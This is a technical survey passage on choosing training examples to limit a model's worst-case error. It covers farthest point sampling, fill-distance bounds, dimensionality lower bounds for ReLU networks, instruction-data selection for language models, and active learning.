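The method's fill distance is always at most twice the smallest possible. Suppose the method has selected k inputs and the fill distance is r. Each selected input is at least r from all the earlier ones, because the fill distance never rises as the selection grows. Some input still in the pool is also at least r from all k, so these k + 1 inputs are all at least r apart. Under any other selection of k examples, two of these inputs must share a nearest example. They can't both be closer than r/2 to it, or they would be closer than r to each other. The other selection therefore has a fill distance of at least r/2. Guaranteeing a factor below 2 is NP-hard.

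The method also keeps the selected inputs apart. *Hierarchical universal open structure dataset for atomistic modeling* (2026) explains that the smallest distance between two selected inputs is never below the fill distance.

Selecting n inputs from a pool of N takes about N × n distance calculations, because each new pick must be compared with every remaining candidate. Climaco and Garcke took roughly 70 seconds on a 48-core machine to select 1,000 inputs from about 3.3 million, each a vector of 256 numbers.

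### A bound on the maximum expected error

Climaco and Garcke prove that the worst expected error on the unlabelled part of the pool grows at most linearly with the fill distance. Let m be the trained model and Y the label of input x, which may be partly random. For absolute error, their theorem gives

$$\max_{x\in D\setminus L}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|Y-m(x)|\ \big|\ x\,\big]\ \le\ h\,(\lambda_m+\lambda_p)+\varepsilon+\varepsilon_L.$$

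Here λ_m is the Lipschitz constant of the trained model, and λ_p is the Lipschitz constant of the average label as a function of the input. The label uncertainty ε bounds how far a label typically lies from the average label for its input. The last term, ε_L, is the largest expected error on the training inputs. The general theorem also covers other error functions that are Lipschitz and convex in the label.

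The proof compares any unlabelled input x with its nearest labelled neighbour, which is at most h away. The model's expected error at the neighbour is at most ε_L. The model's output changes by at most λ_m h between the neighbour and x, and the average label changes by at most λ_p h. The label at x also differs from its average, typically by at most ε. Adding these four amounts gives the bound.

If both Lipschitz constants are 2, ε is 0.05 and ε_L is 0.02, a fill distance of 0.1 guarantees an expected error of at most 0.47 at every input. Halving the fill distance lowers this bound to 0.27, but no selection can lower it below 0.07. With exact labels, a model that fits them all, and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 2h, which matches the guarantee for Lipschitz functions on the circle.

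The builder can compute h before labelling anything, but not the other terms. The constant λ_m depends on the examples chosen and on the training, so the selection with the smallest h may not have the smallest bound. The term ε_L measures error against a fresh label at a training input, so a model that has memorised a wrong label has a large ε_L despite having no training error there. For these reasons, Climaco and Garcke recommend treating the fill distance as a qualitative indicator of robustness, not as a prediction of the maximum error.

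They illustrate this with a linear model trained on 10, 30 or 50 of 1,000 points to predict the product of two coordinates, each between −1 and 1. Farthest point sampling reduced both the bound and the maximum error compared with random selection, but the error levelled off almost at once, and the bound did not reflect this. More data could hardly have helped, because every linear function is wrong by at least 1 at some corner of the square of possible inputs.

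### Experiments on molecules

Chemists often know the structures of a large collection of molecules and need to predict a property that takes a lot of computation to calculate. Climaco and Garcke tested farthest point sampling on three such collections.

| Dataset | Molecules | Numbers describing each | Property to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM7 | 7,165 | 529 | Energy needed to split the molecule into atoms |
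| QM8 | 21,786 | 1,296 | Energy of the lowest singlet excitation |
| QM9 | 130,202 | 1,307 | Energy gap between two key electron orbitals |

The experiments used two kinds of model, each trained on between 1% and 10% of each dataset. One was kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to each training example, and the other was a three-layer neural network. The experiments compared farthest point sampling with random selection, facility location and k-medoids++. The last two try to minimize the sum of the distances instead of the largest distance. Each result is an average of five runs, tested on all the molecules not used for training.

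Farthest point sampling gave the lowest maximum error on all three datasets with both models. The maximum error fell quickly to a plateau, whereas with the other methods it started much higher and declined slowly along with their fill distances. Farthest point sampling did not consistently reduce average error. With the neural network and 5% of the data, it had a higher average error than at least one competitor on every dataset.

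The benefit came mostly from a small number of isolated molecules. In each dataset, some molecules are more than twice as far from their nearest neighbour as is typical. Farthest point sampling selected these molecules even when it chose only 1% of the data, while the other methods mainly chose molecules with close neighbours. After it had selected the first 2%, Climaco and Garcke could choose the rest at random without changing the maximum error much. This suggests using a small part of the training set to cover the pool and the rest to lower the average error.

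The test procedure probably makes the method look better than it is for neural networks. Errors are measured only on molecules that were not selected for training, so selecting the hardest molecules excludes them from the test. This matters little for kernel ridge regression, whose errors on its training molecules were mostly far smaller than its errors on the rest. On QM8 and QM9, however, the network trained on farthest-point selections made its largest errors on the training molecules, so its worst-case error over the whole pool was higher than the reported maximum.

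Climaco and Garcke also tested what happens when nearby inputs do not have similar labels. For every pair of molecules, they compared the distance between the inputs with the difference between the labels. The correlations for the properties in the table were 0.15, 0.22 and 0.27, which were weak but enough for the method to work. Two other properties in QM8, the oscillator strengths, had correlations of 0.07 and −0.03, and farthest point sampling did not significantly reduce their maximum error. A builder could run the same check on a small labelled sample before committing the budget.

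Covering the pool evenly can also increase the error on common inputs. Trestman, Gugler and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Guided Furthest Point Sampling for Robust Training Set Selection*, predicted the energies of six molecules as they moved, using training sets of 50 to 1,000 shapes from pools of 10,000. Farthest point sampling gave a higher average error than random selection. Strained shapes lie farther apart than relaxed ones, so the method picked too many of them. Compared with random selection, it usually had lower errors on strained shapes, but for most of the molecules its errors on relaxed shapes were up to twice as high.

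Trestman and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each candidate's distance by a power of the force on the atoms, which measures how steeply the energy changes. They varied the power from positive to negative during selection so that the training set included both strained and relaxed shapes. At every training-set size, the resulting models had errors equal to or lower than those of models trained on random or farthest-point selections. The method requires forces for the whole pool in advance, so it saves training time, or the computation needed to recalculate labels more accurately, but not the computation needed for the first labels.

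### Classification and random selection

An earlier result did link the fill distance to average error. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, considered classification with C classes, a loss of at most B, and a model with zero loss on its training examples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss over a pool of N inputs is at most

$$h\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_c\,B\,C)+\sqrt{\frac{B^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2N}},$$

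where λ_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and λ_c that of the class probabilities. The number of labels does not appear, so in this bound a new label helps only if it reduces the fill distance.

They tested the idea on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on SVHN, a set of digit images. They measured distances in the network's last layer and retrained the network after each batch of labels. Average accuracy was higher than with random selection or methods that pick the images the model is least sure about. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, which fits the factor C in the bound. They did not report errors on the worst images or classes. Climaco and Garcke's experiments show that the gain in average performance does not carry over to regression in general.

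Neither theorem implies that selecting examples for a small fill distance gives a lower average error than selecting them at random. Average error depends on the typical distance from an input to a labelled example, and random selection keeps that distance small by putting most of the examples where most of the inputs are.

With 1,000 examples on the circle, placing them randomly instead of evenly only doubles the average distance to the nearest example, but it raises the fill distance from 0.0005 to about 0.0037. A gap of length g contains a share g of all inputs, at an average distance of g/4 from the nearest example, so it adds g²/4 to the overall average. The largest random gap, about 0.0075 long, therefore contributes only about 3% of the average distance, but it alone determines the fill distance. Random placement would need about 2,000 examples to match the average distance of even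 spacing and about 9,800 to match its fill distance.

Krieg and Ullrich call a reconstruction method near-optimal if its error is within a constant or logarithmic factor of the best possible. By that standard, random placement on the circle is near-optimal for both the average distance and the fill distance. The factor for the average distance is 2 for any number of examples, while the factor for the fill distance grows with the number of examples and is about 14 for a million.

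Real pools are less uniform than the circle, and random selection leaves larger gaps in them. A random 1% of a pool has a 99% chance of missing any particular isolated input, and the model's largest error may well occur at such an input.

### Diversity-based selection for language models

People who fine-tune language models on instructions, which are requests paired with good responses, often choose a diverse set of examples. According to *MADS* (2026), the most common approach is to embed each example with a pretrained language model such as BERT and then select a spread-out subset using k-means clustering or a k-center method. Nearly all the evidence on whether this helps concerns average performance.

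Wang and Gu (2025), in *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More*, study the smallest distance between any two training inputs, which is twice the separation distance. They prove that a more even distribution tends to increase this distance, and that very close inputs can slow gradient descent. They also prove a bound on the network's approximation error that shrinks as the smallest distance grows, other things being equal. This bound applies to an error averaged over the region between the training inputs, not the largest error.

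The experiments used farthest point sampling to select half of each of two instruction datasets, with 9,000 and 20,000 examples, and fine-tuned the language models LLaMA-1 7B and 13B on the selections. The 13B model reached a training loss of 0.31 in 148 minutes on 10,000 spread-out examples, compared with 281 minutes on 10,000 random ones and 562 on all 20,000. On the ARC Challenge and TruthfulQA tests, the spread-out selections did better than the random ones and about as well as the full data. These are average scores, and the experiments did not measure worst-case error.

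The comparison of training speeds also has two weaknesses. Each model's loss was measured on its own training set, and Wang and Gu observed that the spread-out examples had a lower loss from the start, so they may have been easier for the model. For the smaller dataset, half of the supposedly random selection consisted of examples chosen to lie close together. The comparison is fairer for the larger dataset, where the random half was the first 10,000 examples of a shuffled list.

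Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Rethinking Data Selection*. Their method embeds the pool using the model to be trained, groups it into as many clusters as there are examples to select, and picks one example at random from each cluster. On three multiple-choice datasets, each covering a single kind of task, it did about as well as random selection, and methods that pick the hardest examples often did worse. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, a varied instruction dataset, and measured average performance on three benchmarks.

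| Benchmark | Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| | Clusters | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | |
| BBH (reasoning) | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| | Clusters | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | |
| HumanEval (programming) | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
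| | Clusters | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | |

Selecting by cluster beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Most of the differences are small. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a three-point gap there is about five problems.

Pandia and colleagues attribute the strength of random selection to its good "coverage", by which they mean how closely each cluster's share of the selected examples matches its share of the pool. Climaco and Garcke use the word differently. Random selection matched these shares better than any of the difficulty-based methods, and across models and datasets, better coverage went with higher accuracy (rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in absolute value). But a selection can match the shares closely and still have a large fill distance, because leaving out a few isolated inputs barely changes the shares. The result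 therefore supports using representative data to improve average accuracy, but does not establish whether such data reduces worst-case error.

Selection can produce better average results when it also considers quality. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 of 939,000 Tülu 3 examples by how many underrepresented concepts each one added, giving more weight to examples with high quality scores. Models of three sizes trained on this selection had higher average scores than models trained on random examples or on the full data. The gain can't be attributed to diversity alone, because the method also limits how many examples of each length it selects.

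Some diversity rules control only the separation distance. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranks candidates by how informative they are and goes down the list, adding an example only if it is not too similar to any already selected. This prevents near-duplicates, but selection stops when the budget runs out, and whole regions of the pool may be left uncovered because their examples ranked low.

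### Choosing the embedding

All these methods depend on how the builder chooses to measure distance. Wang and Gu averaged fixed vectors for the words in each example. This ignores word order, so "take drug A before drug B" and "take drug B before drug A" get the same embedding even if only one of them is safe. By the fill distance, the second sentence is perfectly covered once the first has a label. In Climaco and Garcke's theorem, the conflict is part of the label uncertainty, ε. If the right labels are 0 and 1 and the two sentences are equally common, ε is at least 0.5 no matter how much data is added.

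Embeddings from a pretrained language model usually take word order into account, but *MADS* points out that selection methods that rely on additional models do not use the internal representations of the model being trained. Sener and Savarese took embeddings from the trained model itself, as did Pandia and colleagues, who tried several layers and got the best results from the last. Using the trained model requires running it once over the whole pool, and its embeddings change as training proceeds, so a selection that covers the pool well before fine-tuning may cover it less well afterwards.

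The correlation check can help to compare embeddings, but it averages over all pairs of inputs and can miss a few that violate the assumption. Checking the closest pairs in a labelled sample can reveal some of these. If labels are exact, the difference between two labels divided by the distance between their inputs cannot exceed λ_p. So if two inputs 0.01 apart have labels 0 and 1, λ_p is at least 100. With a fill distance of 0.05, the bound on the error is then at least 5, which is useless for labels between 0 and 1.

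### Outliers, wrong labels and close inputs with different answers

Farthest point sampling can select mostly corrupted examples. Suppose 100 inputs in a pool of 10,000 are corrupted, and each corrupted input is farther from everything else than any two normal inputs are from each other. If the method starts at a normal input and selects 100 examples, the other 99 will all be corrupted. A random selection of the same size would contain about one corrupted input. Cui and colleagues warn of the same problem in instruction data, where rare or noisy examples can look valuable because they add something new, so they weight examples by quality.

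Sener and Savarese's method can leave up to 0.01% of the pool uncovered, or five images in 50,000. The fill distance then applies only to the remaining inputs, much as a bound on a high quantile of the error ignores the worst few cases. However, the method doesn't distinguish corrupted files from rare but genuine cases when it leaves inputs uncovered. For a builder concerned with worst-case error, those rare cases may be the main reason to cover the pool, so someone should look at the isolated inputs before discarding them.

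Wrong labels do more damage on isolated inputs, because there are no nearby examples to reveal or average out the mistake. If an isolated input's label is off by 5 and the model memorises it, predictions throughout the surrounding region may be off by about 5. Since farthest point sampling selects such inputs, it makes sense to get a second label for the most isolated ones. Averaging two independent labels halves the variance of the noise, and a disagreement between them flags a possible mistake.

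When two inputs lie close together but need different answers, selecting by distance can leave one of them out of the training set. Once one is labeled, farthest point sampling won't select the other until almost everything else has been added. A rule that rejects near-duplicates may exclude it altogether. A builder who knows of such pairs has to add both members by hand.

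## How many examples a guarantee for every input needs

Guarantees based only on distance require impractically many examples when inputs have many coordinates. Suppose an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the builder wants a training example within 0.1 of every input in each coordinate. One example covers at most a cube with sides of 0.2, which has a volume of 0.2ᵈ, so the builder needs at least 5ᵈ examples. A grid with the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in each coordinate uses exactly that many.

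The grid has 25 points for d = 2, about 9.8 million for d = 10 and about 10⁷⁰ for d = 100. Reducing the maximum distance from an input to its nearest grid point from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the number of points by 2ᵈ. Mathematicians call this exponential growth in d the curse of dimensionality. If f has Lipschitz constant L, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the grid for a distance of 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 0.1L, and no smaller set of points can guarantee this.

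Smoothness helps less in high dimensions than in one. With s bounded derivatives, the best achievable error falls in proportion to n^(−s/d), so for d = 100 and s = 10 halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many examples. Even infinitely smooth functions suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Krieg and Ullrich present a proof by Novak and Woźniakowski for functions whose partial derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. The proof uses all products of the sums x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on in which each sum appears at most once. For even d there are 2^(d/2) such products. With fewer examples than products, some nonzero linear combination f of the products is zero at every example. When f is scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1, it belongs to the class and is a fooling function, so no method can guarantee an error below 1. Predicting zero everywhere already guarantees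 an error of at most 1 without any data, and for d = 100 no method can guarantee less with fewer than 2⁵⁰ examples, about 10¹⁵.

### The bounds for ReLU networks

Sometimes the builder knows that the target is itself a neural network of moderate size, for instance when copying a model by querying it. Berner and colleagues show that this knowledge is not enough. Their theorem concerns networks with d inputs, L layers (at least three) of width up to 3d, and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The number c limits the size of the weights and biases in each layer. If a method recovers every such network to within ε on every input from m exact labels, then

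$$m\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{d},\qquad \Omega=\begin{cases}\dfrac{c^{L}\,d^{\,1-2/q}}{8\cdot 3^{2/q}} & \text{if } q\le 2,\\[3mm] \dfrac{c^{L}\,(3d)^{(L-1)(1-2/q)}}{48} & \text{if } q\ge 2.\end{cases}$$

The parameter q determines how c limits the weights and biases. With q = ∞, every weight and bias is at most c in absolute value. With q = 2, the squares of the weights in a layer add up to at most c², and so do the squares of the biases.

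For d = 15, c = 2, L = 7, q = ∞ and ε = 1/1024, the theorem requires at least 10¹⁶⁰ examples, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A network of this size has only 11,116 weights and biases and can represent the target exactly, but no feasible number of labels is enough to identify it.

The proof constructs a network with a spike where there are no samples. Three ReLU units can form a triangular bump in one coordinate. Adding d such bumps, one per coordinate, and subtracting a threshold leaves a function that is nonzero only when every coordinate is near a chosen centre, that is, inside a small cube. If the cubes have sides of about m^(−1/d), more than m of them fit side by side, so at least one contains none of the m samples. A network with its spike in that cube is a fooling function, because it has the same label as the zero function at every sample. Each further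 layer can make the spike taller, which is why the bound grows quickly with depth.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on ε. For q ≤ 2, (√d·cᴸ/ε)ᵈ examples are enough. Their method bounds the network's Lipschitz constant and predicts a constant value on each small region. Knowing that the target is a ReLU network therefore does not change the exponent d that a Lipschitz constant alone would give.

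The gap between the two bounds is large, and it matters for networks with small weights. In the same example with q = 2, the lower bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples for ε = 0.001 but only 5 for ε = 0.01, where the upper bound is about 10⁷⁰. So for strongly regularised networks and moderate accuracy, the theorem does not establish whether a guarantee is possible with a practical number of examples. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is quite optimal.

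The earlier experiment with a second network as the target was one of the researchers' 8,640 runs of ordinary training. The targets were networks with random weights, 40 for each setting. They had one or three inputs, and the runs used between 100 and 100,000 samples. For each method, the researchers recorded the error on the hardest target. The largest error stayed clearly above the average error, and with one input it seemed to stop improving as the number of samples increased. The samples came from a uniform distribution, so the experiments do not show how much a better placement would have helped. The true maximum errors may also be higher, because the researchers estimated them at randomly drawn inputs.

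### Why average error needs so much less data

To make the average error small, the number of examples only has to grow polynomially with d, because a narrow spike in many dimensions takes up almost no volume. Suppose a model is exact except for one cone-shaped error of height 0.1 and slope 1. With d = 10, the model's root-mean-square error over the unit cube is about 0.0000002. When training minimises average error, removing such a spike barely improves the objective.

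*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for least-squares training on random data. The proof assumes conditions that make the problem easier: uniform inputs, bounded noise, a target with at least two derivatives, and fitted networks whose Lipschitz constants stay bounded. Even so, a ReLU network's expected uniform error on the hardest such target falls no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)). The root-mean-square error of the same networks can reach the best possible rate, n^(−α/(2α+d)), where α is the number of derivatives. For d = 10 and α = 10, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 8 times as much data, while halving the uniform error takes at least about 2,000 times as much.

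This second theorem covers one way of fitting one kind of network, so it might not hold for other methods, whereas the bound of Berner and colleagues applies to every method.

### Choosing samples in response to earlier labels

Berner and colleagues' ReLU bound holds even for methods that choose inputs at random and use earlier labels to pick the next input. They divide the domain into so many cubes that any m samples miss at least half of them, then place a spike in a randomly chosen cube. The samples miss the spike with probability at least one half. Every label is zero until a sample hits the spike, so the earlier labels don't help the method find it.

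A classical theorem covers the many other classes that are both convex and symmetric. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and symmetric if it contains −f whenever it contains f. Krieg and Ullrich explain that for such classes, adaptive choice can reduce the worst-case error of a deterministic method by at most a factor of two.

When an adaptive method is run on the zero function, it chooses some set of inputs. Let r be the largest value that any member of the class can take while being zero at all those inputs. A member that reaches r is a fooling function, so the method's worst-case error is at least r. Now suppose we use the same inputs for every target. If two members g and h agree on all the labels, then (g − h)/2 also belongs to the class and is zero at those inputs, so g and h differ by at most 2r. Picking any member that fits the labels therefore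 gives an error of at most 2r, which is at most twice the adaptive method's worst-case error. When the goal is uniform error, a fixed design can do exactly as well as an adaptive one.

Allowing randomness as well as adaptive choice increases the possible improvement. *On the Power of Adaption and Randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) bounds their combined benefit for convex, symmetric classes. If the best adaptive, randomised method has a uniform error that falls like n^(−a), then a linear formula using a fixed set of inputs has an error that falls at least as fast as n^(−(a−1)), up to factors smaller than any power of n. This limit is loose in high dimensions. For a Lipschitz function of 100 variables, the error with fixed inputs falls like n^(−0.01). The theorem alone would permit an adaptive method to reach n^(−1.01), but the hidden-spike argument rules that out. For the infinitely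 smooth functions above, Krieg and Ullrich cite a proof that the curse of dimensionality remains even for adaptive, randomised methods.

The gain can be as large as the theorem permits if the method can take more powerful measurements. Kunsch and Wnuk (2024), in *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information*, approximate a long list of numbers with a small error in every entry. Their method assigns the entries to random groups, measures sums over the groups with random signs, and searches the most promising groups for large entries. Its advantage over the best non-adaptive randomised method is of order n, apart from logarithmic factors. A dataset builder cannot use this method, because a label gives the right answer for one input, not a sum over thousands of inputs.

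Adaptive choice helps with ordinary labels when the class is not symmetric. An example is the class of increasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that change by at most √|x − y| between x and y. The best uniform error falls like n^(−1/2) with inputs fixed in advance, and like log(n)/n with adaptive choice. An increasing function can't have a hidden spike, because it would have to come down again. If two labels are equal, the function is therefore constant between them, and the builder can put the remaining samples where the labels differ. Active learning can save labels in some classification problems for a similar reason.

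The builder can also use labels to decide when to stop collecting data. In *Adaptive Approximation for Multivariate Linear Problems with Inputs Lying in a Cone*, Ding, Hickernell and colleagues (2019) replace a fixed limit on the function's size, which users rarely know, with the assumption that early measurements are informative. Their measurements are coefficients in a series expansion of the function. One version of the method uses a pilot sample to bound the size of the whole function, and another uses the rate at which the measured coefficients shrink to bound the part that remains unmeasured. The algorithm takes more measurements until the error bound is small enough, so easy functions need fewer measurements than hard ones. The researchers leave the extension to ordinary function values as an open problem.

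### Structure that makes a guarantee affordable

If the builder knows that a function f of 100 variables is a sum of 100 functions of one variable each, 401 labels are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1L. The same guarantee required 10⁷⁰ examples for a general Lipschitz function. The builder labels the centre of the cube, b = (0.5, …, 0.5), and the 400 points that differ from b in one coordinate, where that coordinate is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. To predict f at a new input, the builder rounds each coordinate to the nearest grid value, looks up how much f changes when that coordinate alone moves from 0.5 to that value, and adds the 100 changes to f(b). Errors in the labels can add up, because each prediction combines so many of them. If each label is off by up to 0.001, the prediction can be off by a further 0.199.

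Krieg and Ullrich report that other kinds of structure also remove the exponential growth. But most of these results bound the root-mean-square error and do not automatically carry over to the uniform error.

| What the builder knows about f | Error the result limits | Examples needed as d grows |
|---|---|---|
| A product of one-variable Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1 | Uniform | Polynomial |
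| A sum of smooth terms that each depend on few variables | Root-mean-square | Polynomial |
| Smooth, with later variables mattering less and less | Root-mean-square | Polynomial, if their influence falls fast enough |
| Smooth, and unchanged when the variables swap places | Root-mean-square, with random samples | A bound that does not depend on d |

Krieg and Ullrich also give a general condition for uniform error. Suppose that for every n there are n fixed functions such that each target is within R·n^(−a) of some weighted sum of them on every input, where a is greater than ½. Then 4(4R/ε)^(1/(a−½)) examples, suitably rounded up, are enough for a uniform error of ε. With R = 1, a = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 6,400 examples. The dimension d affects this number only through R, so the number is polynomial in d if R is.

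Researchers often attribute the success of deep networks to a different structure. According to *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025), no approximation method can avoid the curse of dimensionality if the only assumption is a kind of smoothness that suffers from it. The possible remedies are a different smoothness class or extra structure, such as inputs on a low-dimensional surface or a target composed of simpler functions. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of deep learning based on "compositional sparsity", argues that deep networks can use such a composition to avoid needing exponentially many parameters.

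Needing few parameters doesn't mean needing few examples. The spike in the ReLU proof is built from simple pieces, namely one-variable bumps, sums of two numbers, and a threshold, so a class that allows every composition of simple Lipschitz functions still contains the hidden spikes. Compositional structure can explain why a network of reasonable size can represent the right behaviour, but a uniform guarantee needs a further assumption that excludes the spikes.

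That assumption can be a limit on the network's derivatives. Ding, Li and colleagues study networks with smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU, which have largely replaced ReLU in modern models, and fit only networks whose derivatives of every order stay within set limits. A large error confined to a very small region would break those limits, so a small average error implies a small uniform error. If the target is a composition of functions that each have few inputs or many derivatives, the rate at which the uniform error falls depends on the hardest of those functions rather than on d.

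The result is still far from practical use. The theorem requires at least D⁴W⁶ examples for a network of depth D and width W, which is 10¹⁶ for a depth of 10 and a width of 100. Inputs must also occur with positive density throughout the cube. The constant in the bound depends on d, and a constant can be huge even when the rate is good. For one of the smoothness classes that Krieg and Ullrich discuss, the error falls at a rate almost independent of d, yet the number of examples needed for a fixed uniform error grows exponentially with d.

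### Networks whose training error controls their largest error

Another approach is to restrict the model so that it cannot hide an error between training inputs. Winckelman and Foucart (2026), in *A Different Perspective on Out-of-Sample Generalization*, consider a set Σ of candidate models and define η as the largest possible ratio between two quantities: how far two candidates differ anywhere in the domain, and how far they differ on the training inputs. For a model S from Σ and labels yᵢ, they prove that

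$$\max_x|f(x)-S(x)|\ \le\ (1+\eta)\,\inf_{Z\in\Sigma}\max_x|f(x)-Z(x)|\;+\;\eta\Big(\max_i|y_i-S(x_i)|+\max_i|y_i-f(x_i)|\Big).$$

The first term measures how closely the best candidate can match f. The other two are the training error and the label error. For polynomial interpolation, η is the Lebesgue constant.

For ordinary ReLU networks η is infinite, because two networks can agree on every training input and differ elsewhere. For example, a single ReLU unit can be zero at all the training inputs and rise beyond them. Winckelman and Foucart show that neither typical limits on the size of the weights nor keeping the network's kinks apart solves this problem.

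With one input variable, a different restriction works. The number of training inputs is even, and in sorted order the network may have at most one kink between the second and third, one between the fourth and fifth, and so on, and nowhere else. Every straight piece of the network then contains at least two training inputs, and the network's values at those inputs determine the line. On an evenly spaced grid that includes both ends of the interval, η is 3. If some allowed network is within 0.01 of f everywhere, the labels are exact, and the trained network is within 0.02 of every label, then the trained network's error on every input is at most 4 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.10.

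The placement of the data still matters. With m random inputs, η is probably at least of order m, because some inputs fall very close together and a small disagreement there can grow into a large one further along the line. Dropping one of two nearly identical inputs can help. Winckelman and Foucart have no such construction for several input variables, and they describe their result as a prerequisite for that case.

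### What a builder would have to know about a language model's task

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but an attacker may still enter them. No dataset can cover more than a tiny share of these prompts, so any guarantee depends on assumptions about the right answers.

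The negative theorems show that every method does badly on some target in the class, but not that a particular language model has hidden failures. Berner and colleagues leave open whether a method also does badly on typical targets, and they have not extended their proof to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A real model's task may have far more structure than an arbitrary network. But to use that structure in a guarantee, we have to specify it, and it has to hold on every prompt in the domain.

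Meaningful prompts may lie near a low-dimensional surface in the embedding space. If ten coordinates could describe that surface, the count at the start of this section would drop from 10⁷⁰ or more to about ten million examples, but the guarantee would cover only prompts near the surface. The right answer and the trained model's output would also both have to change slowly along the surface, with known Lipschitz constants. The embedding would therefore have to separate requests that differ by one word but need opposite answers.

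A second way to get a guarantee for every input uses known features. Suppose the right answer is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and some weighted sum of 1,000 known features comes within δ of it on every prompt. We can choose the prompts by an optimal design for those features, collect exact scores, and fit the weights by least squares, counting each prompt in proportion to its share in the design. The fitted sum then differs from the best sum by at most δ in root mean square over the design. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the two differ by at most √1,000 × δ on any prompt. Because the best sum is itself within δ of the right score, the fitted sum's error is at most (1 + √1,000)δ, or about 33δ. An optimal design needs at most 1,000 × 1,001/2 different prompts, or about 500,000.

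A dataset of that size is practical to collect, but the assumption behind it is very strong. To guarantee an error of 0.1, δ can be no larger than about 0.003, and this bound has to hold for prompts in rare languages, in ciphers and in formats that nobody has thought of yet. Testing the features on a sample of prompts cannot establish the bound, because the features can fail in a region between the tested prompts, just as a spike can lie between them. The evidence would have to come from understanding the task or how the features work.

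A builder who cannot justify such an assumption can still restrict the inputs the system accepts. A form with five fields and ten options in each, for example, allows 100,000 inputs, and the builder can check the output for every one.

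## Choosing examples in response to the model: active learning

In active learning, the builder labels data in rounds and uses the current model to decide what to label next. The builder first labels a few inputs chosen at random and trains a model on them, then repeatedly scores every unlabelled input in the pool, labels those with the highest scores, and retrains. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes this as the pattern behind most strategies in use. The previous section's theorems limit what any such loop can guarantee for every input, but in some problems active learning greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

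### The main scores

An uncertainty score ranks inputs by how uncertain the model's output looks. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, test three common versions for classifiers that output a probability for each class. One picks the inputs whose highest probability is lowest, another those with the smallest margin between the top two probabilities, and the third those with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. These scores can pick different inputs. If the model outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one input and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another, the margin score picks the first and the other two pick the second.

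Uncertainty scores can be high both for inputs the model has yet to learn and for inputs whose right label is unclear. If annotators split evenly over some kind of request, a perfectly trained model outputs 0.5 for it, and the loop may keep requesting labels there without improving the model. To tell these cases apart, disagreement scores compare several models that all fit the labels so far. If every model outputs 0.5, another label will probably change little, but if half of them output nearly 0 and the rest nearly 1, a label would show which half is wrong.

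Expected-change scores estimate how much a new label would alter the model. The label is still unknown, so the score averages over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Take logistic regression with feature vector φ(x) and predicted probability p. The gradient that training would follow has length (1 − p)‖φ(x)‖ if the label is 1 and p‖φ(x)‖ if it is 0, so the expected length is

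$$p(1-p)\|\varphi(x)\|+(1-p)\,p\,\|\varphi(x)\|=2p(1-p)\|\varphi(x)\|.$$

An input with p = 0.5 scores 0.5‖φ(x)‖, and one with p = 0.99 scores only about 0.02‖φ(x)‖.

The highest-scoring inputs are often near-duplicates, so labeling a batch of them is wasteful. Hybrid methods also select for diversity. BADGE, which Hacohen and colleagues also test, computes the gradient each input would produce if the model's prediction were right. It then selects a batch of inputs whose gradients are large and point in different directions.

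Active learning uses the model to choose examples, so the resulting dataset may suit only that model. Selection by distance avoids this drawback, as Climaco and Garcke point out.

### Thresholds and hidden intervals

Suppose inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the right label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 above it. A builder who labels randomly chosen inputs needs about 1,000 of them to bring the error rate down to 0.001, because the examples on either side of the threshold have to be about that close together. An adaptive builder labels the input at 0.5 first. If the label is 1, the threshold lies below 0.5 and the builder labels 0.25 next; otherwise the builder labels 0.75. Each label halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 long. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses this example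 to show that the number of labels can grow like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate. For an error rate of one in a million, the adaptive builder needs about 20 labels instead of about a million.

The largest error is still 1, since the model may be wrong at any input in the last interval. But if the threshold assumption holds and the labels are right, the builder knows that every possible error lies in that interval, and can send inputs that fall there to a person.

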